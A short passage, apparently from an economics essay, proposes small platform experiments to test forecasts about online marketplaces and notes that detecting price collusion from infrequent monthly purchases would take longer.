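Platforms can check several of these forecasts with small experiments. A service marketplace could delay a random sample of replies by five seconds, and a task market could pay a losing bidder to do one task in every hundred and compare the results. The forecast about repeated contact will take longer to test. A company that buys boxes once a month sees only 12 winning prices a year, and it would need to compare prices across many kinds of supplies to distinguish collusion from an ordinary rise in cardboard prices.
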